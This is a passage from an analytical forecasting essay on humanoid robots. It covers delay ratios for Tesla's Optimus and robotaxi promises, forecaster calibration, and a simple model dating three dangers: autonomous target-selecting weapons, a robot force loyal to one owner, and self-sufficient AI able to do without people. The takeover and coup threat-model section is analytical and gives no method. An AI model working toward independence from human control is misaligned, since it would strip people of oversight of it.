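The same record therefore supports anything from 5 to 33 percent, depending on how many of the forecasts count as independent. If the 18 forecasts are worth about four independent ones, the estimate is 17 percent. Adding ten more missed dates for self-driving cars would lower the 5 percent to about 3 percent but would add little evidence about humanoids. The 33 percent also depends heavily on the rule's starting point of a 50 percent chance before any evidence, which is generous for a machine that nobody has yet made work.

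Musk's own promises about Optimus are a closer match. Of the six, two came true, three failed, and one, deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026, will almost certainly fail. Counting that one as a failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 38 percent chance that such a promise comes true. But the two that came true were to build a prototype and a production line. None of the three promises about useful work or outside deliveries has come true, which gives 20 percent by the same rule, though two of those three were nearly the same promise.

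Tesla's recent statements suggest an even lower probability. In October, Musk expected the remaining problems with the robot's AI, mechanics and reliability to be solved around the end of 2027, as Lambert reported. On that schedule, Tesla would have to solve them and have a thousand robots working for customers within the same few weeks. Musk also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027, according to 易. About 10 percent seems fair for the strict test. A looser test that also counted robots in Tesla's own factories might deserve 20 percent.

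### How late it is likely to be

The delay ratio is the time an event took divided by the time forecast for it. In April 2016, Paul Christiano gave a 60 percent chance that driverless ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023, 87 months later. The tenth market opened on 24 February 2026, when Waymo started carrying passengers in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to the Associated Press (2026). That was 118 months after the forecast, so the ratio is 118 ÷ 87, or about 1.4.

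Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) explains that only invited riders could use the new services at first. Waymo opened Dallas to everyone in August and San Antonio in October. If a city counts only after its service opens to everyone, Waymo probably reached its tenth around mid-October, and the ratio is still only about 1.45. A more lenient count could reach ten sooner by counting cities in the San Francisco Bay Area separately, since Waymo treats the whole area as one market. These choices matter little over a forecast this long, but they could double the ratio for a forecast of a few months.

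A forecaster who gives even odds that something will happen by a certain date should see it happen later than that about half the time, so a ratio of 1.4 also isn't a sign of bad forecasting.

The table applies the same calculation to seven forecasts, with the time taken measured up to early December 2026.

| Forecast, and when it was made | Months forecast | Months taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
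| Optimus production starts at Fremont (January 2026) | 11 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Driverless taxis in ten of the 50 largest US cities (July 2023) | 30 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Driverless taxis in ten US cities (April 2016) | 87 | 118 | 1.4 |
| Tesla taxis in Austin with nobody in the car (January 2025) | 5 | About 18 | About 3.6 |
| Ford taxis without a steering wheel (August 2016) | 64 | Over 123 | At least 1.9 |
| Several thousand useful Optimus robots (January 2025) | 11 | Over 22 | At least 2.0 |
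| A million Tesla robotaxis (April 2019) | 20 | Over 91 | At least 4.5 |

The last three events have not happened, so their ratios are lower bounds that rise every month. Statisticians call such cases censored. Excluding them because they have no final figure would remove the longest delays. The median ratio is about 1.25 for the four finished cases and at least 1.9 for all seven. The ten-city forecast was also unfinished until February 2026, so before then it would have been excluded too.

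This estimate uses the median ratio because some of these events may never happen. Ford's self-driving company has closed, for example, so its ratio could be infinite, which would make the average infinite but not the median. The seven cases illustrate the method and are not a random sample, so the ratio of 1.9 may not hold for other forecasts.

Musk's latest date for Tesla is the end of 2027, about 13 months from December 2026. Multiplying those 13 months by ratios of 1.4, 2 and 3.6 moves the date to mid-2028, early 2029 and late 2030, respectively.

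Tesla's own changing dates provide a check on this estimate. Over 21 months of work, the expected wait for outside deliveries shrank by only about six months. At that pace, eliminating the remaining 14-month wait would take 49 months (14 × 21 ÷ 6), which also ends in late 2030. Tesla now has a production line, so it may well go faster.

A reasonable estimate from this evidence is a 10 percent chance that the strict test is met by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2029 and 80 percent by the end of 2033. The remaining 20 percent covers later dates and the possibility that Tesla gives up or turns Optimus into a different product.

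### Reasons to distrust this record

Executives' promises aren't calibrated forecasts, since they come without probabilities and lean towards early dates. Their past delays are therefore a better guide to correcting another executive's promise, which has the same bias, than to correcting an independent estimate. Denain and Rivière don't sell robots, so it would make no sense to double the time in their production forecasts because Musk was late.

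People also remember and retell famous failures more than forecasts that came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a complete record. It publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Laplace's rule applied to the full hits gives 48 percent, almost ten times the figure from Brooks's chart. However, most of these predictions looked only a year ahead, and the people who made them also graded them.

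One of the missed forecasts was too sceptical about humanoids. In 2024, the State of AI Report predicted that investment in them would trail off because companies would struggle to find a market. Companies did struggle to find useful work for the robots, but investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025.

The most serious objection is that many forecasts underestimated how quickly AI software would improve. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts in these subjects and others were "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

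| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

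Language models produced all four surprises, so the surprises are no more independent of one another than the 18 missed forecasts for self-driving cars. But experts have since made the same kind of mistake. In one round of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI reached that score soon after the survey closed.

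The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over the nine months to spring 2026, the panel raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040.

Forecasters do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their predictions for 2025 were about right on most tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

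Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast physical technology, but there they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times.

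Robots need both software and factories, so a forecast can't simply assume that either kind of error will repeat. It is most sensible to estimate the parts separately. Past delays are good evidence about how long durability, factories and safety trials will take, but much poorer evidence about how soon a model will be able to plan a repair or control an arm.

In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. Anyone who departs from the trend in robot production or reliability should therefore have a specific reason. Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks to humanity, so finding out whether Cotra or Lee is better at predicting next year is unlikely to settle their argument.

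### Current forecasts for robots

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Demand for 30,000 humanoids a year | 2026 |
| Denain and Rivière | Output of about 200,000 humanoids a year if growth slows | End of 2027 |
| Musk | A useful Optimus made at scale | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Malcolm Davis | Humanoids possibly practical on the battlefield | 2031 to 2036 |
| Brooks | Robot hands still far worse than human hands | Beyond 2036 |
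| Cotra | AI more likely than not to be self-sufficient | Within ten years |
| Lee | Even odds of self-sufficient AI | In about 50 years |

These forecasts concern different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Factories could build 200,000 humanoids a year while the robots' hands remained poor. Davis's soldiers might find a use for such robots, and Lee could still be right that AI would need people for decades.

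In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks states that none of his predictions covers what happens after the ten years end. His "beyond 2036" for good robot hands is therefore a lower bound, and using 2037 as his expected date would attribute to him a forecast he didn't make.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) sees promise for humanoids in specialised industrial and healthcare jobs. It says the speed of progress depends on high-quality training data and on how well developers combine large AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Tesla is trying to do something close to this with its practice robots, so that programme's results will be informative whether or not the robots sell.

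In April 2026, Denain and Rivière also launched a series of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. These forecasts change over time, so they are best checked on the day of the estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast did much better than individual forecasters, so a large gap between a private estimate and the Metaculus figure needs an explanation.

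### Dates for three dangers

A danger from robots becomes possible when three conditions hold. The machines must have the ability, there must be enough of them, and whoever would use them must control them. Building the machines and gaining control can go on at the same time, so a simple model is

date = year the ability arrives + the longer of (years to build enough, years to gain control)

The inputs below are illustrative judgements informed by the evidence, and readers who disagree can replace them. Each cell gives an early, a middle and a late value.

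| Input | Weapons that routinely choose targets | Robot force loyal to one owner | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the ability arrives | Already here | 2030 / 2035 / 2045 | 2031 / 2040 / 2060 |
| Years to build enough | 0 | 0 / 2 / 5 | 3 / 8 / 20 |
| Years to gain control | 1 / 3 / 9 | 1 / 3 / 8 | 0 / 2 / 10 |
| **Year it becomes possible** | **2027 / 2029 / 2035** | **2031 / 2038 / 2053** | **2034 / 2048 / 2080** |

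**Armed drones and ground robots** are already dangerous, so the table uses a higher threshold and estimates when an army will routinely let them pick and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The machines already exist in large numbers, so the remaining question is whether commanders will allow this. "Control" here means commanders' willingness to rely on the machines, and a losing army might decide to do so within a week.

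**A robot force loyal to one owner** means about 100,000 machines that can guard buildings, search rooms and make arrests with little human help. The early and middle dates for ability follow the Chinese military study that expected suitable machines between 2030 and 2035. The late date allows for the possibility that Brooks is right about robots' hands and falls. Building enough robots might add no time if companies already have hundreds of thousands in warehouses when the software becomes good enough. An update could give all of them the ability at once, and a government could seize or buy them. Control takes longer, because the owner has to arm the robots, put them under one command and get past the courts, officers and engineers who might object. In some countries, those people would prevent the owner from ever gaining control.

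**Self-sufficient AI** has the widest range. The early case is close to Cotra's view and the late one to Lee's. The middle value of eight years to build enough robots comes from Binder's model, in which there are hundreds of millions of robots by then. The late value of 20 years is Lee's upper figure for going from a working prototype to a similar number of affordable robots.

The input that matters most is the one that shifts the estimated date furthest when it alone moves from its early to its late value and the others stay at their middle values.

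| Input moved | Weapons | Loyal force | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | No change | 15 years (2033 to 2048) | 29 years (2039 to 2068) |
| Numbers | No change | 2 years (2038 to 2040) | 17 years (2043 to 2060) |
| Control | 8 years (2027 to 2035) | 6 years (2037 to 2043) | 2 years (2048 to 2050) |

The dates for the loyal force and for self-sufficient AI depend mostly on when robots can do the work reliably. Production also matters a good deal for self-sufficiency, but very little for a force of 100,000. A robot that can search an unfamiliar building is therefore better evidence about the risk of a coup than another factory announcement. The date for weapons depends instead on what commanders permit.

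The model treats the inputs as independent, but a leap in AI would probably bring the ability forward and speed up the factories too. Early values therefore tend to occur together, as do late ones, which makes very early and very late dates more likely than if the inputs were independent. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will replace the best AI researchers in 2027, the early columns deserve much more weight, but they still would not be certain, because somebody would have to build and test the robots.

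These are dates when a danger becomes possible, not predictions of when anyone will act on it. A coup or a takeover could be possible for a long time before anyone attempts one.

### What should change the estimate

Sales figures and launch events are weak evidence of reliability, the input with the largest effect on two of the three dates. The observations in this table would be stronger evidence, though the thresholds are again judgements.

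| Observation | Recent figure | Reason for an earlier date | Reason for a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work without an operator | More than 100,000 crates moved by Agility's Digit at one warehouse | One maker has 1,000 robots working full shifts unaided | Makers still don't disclose how often people help |
| Hours between failures | Tesla is still trying to ensure that Optimus lasts more than a month | 2,000 hours between repairs, about a year of single shifts | Repairs every few weeks in 2029 |
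| Human interventions | 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles for Waymo in California | A tenfold fall while the fleet grows | No fall by 2028 |
| Reducer output | About 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal a year | Output triples by 2028 | Output fails to double by 2028 |
| Military and police orders | Research contracts and single humanoids | An order for thousands of robots that can work indoors | Trials end without orders |
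| Approval of strikes | Official policies still promise human judgement or control | An army drops approval of individual strikes | A binding treaty that the main military powers join |

Unaided paid work deserves the most attention, because it tests ability, durability and cost together. The public evidence for it is growing slowly. Techstrong (2026), in a review with figures as of August 2026, still gave Digit's total at that warehouse as over 100,000 crates, which it had passed by November 2025. Agility may not have published a newer number, but it would have every reason to announce that its robots were suddenly doing far more work.

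The human intervention rate, which Brooks calls the key metric for self-driving cars, is just as useful for judging the dangers of robots, because it shows how much a ruler or an AI would still depend on people. Any report of the rate has to include the conditions the robots operated in, because a company can lower its rate by keeping its robots on easy routes, as Waymo would if it kept its cars off freeways permanently.

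Reducer production matters mainly for self-sufficient AI. A forecaster first has to resolve the conflicting figures for strain wave reducers, because growth is hard to track from an unknown starting point.

Tesla has also set some earlier deadlines. Musk promised a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed by about the end of December 2026, and Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip in the robot around April 2027, according to Lambert. Production at the Texas factory is due around the summer. If these dates slip by several months, the end-of-2027 date is very unlikely to be met.

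How far news should move an estimate depends on how much more likely the news is if the forecast is on track than if it isn't. A 10 percent chance that Tesla will meet its date is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that in June 2027 Tesla lets an outside inspector confirm that 200 Optimus robots are working full shifts unaided in its factories, and that this is six times as likely if Tesla is going to meet its date as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 9, which is a 40 percent chance. A polished video might be only 1.2 times as likely, and would raise the chance from 10 percent to about 12. It helps to write these multipliers down before the news arrives, because a good video is very persuasive when it first appears.
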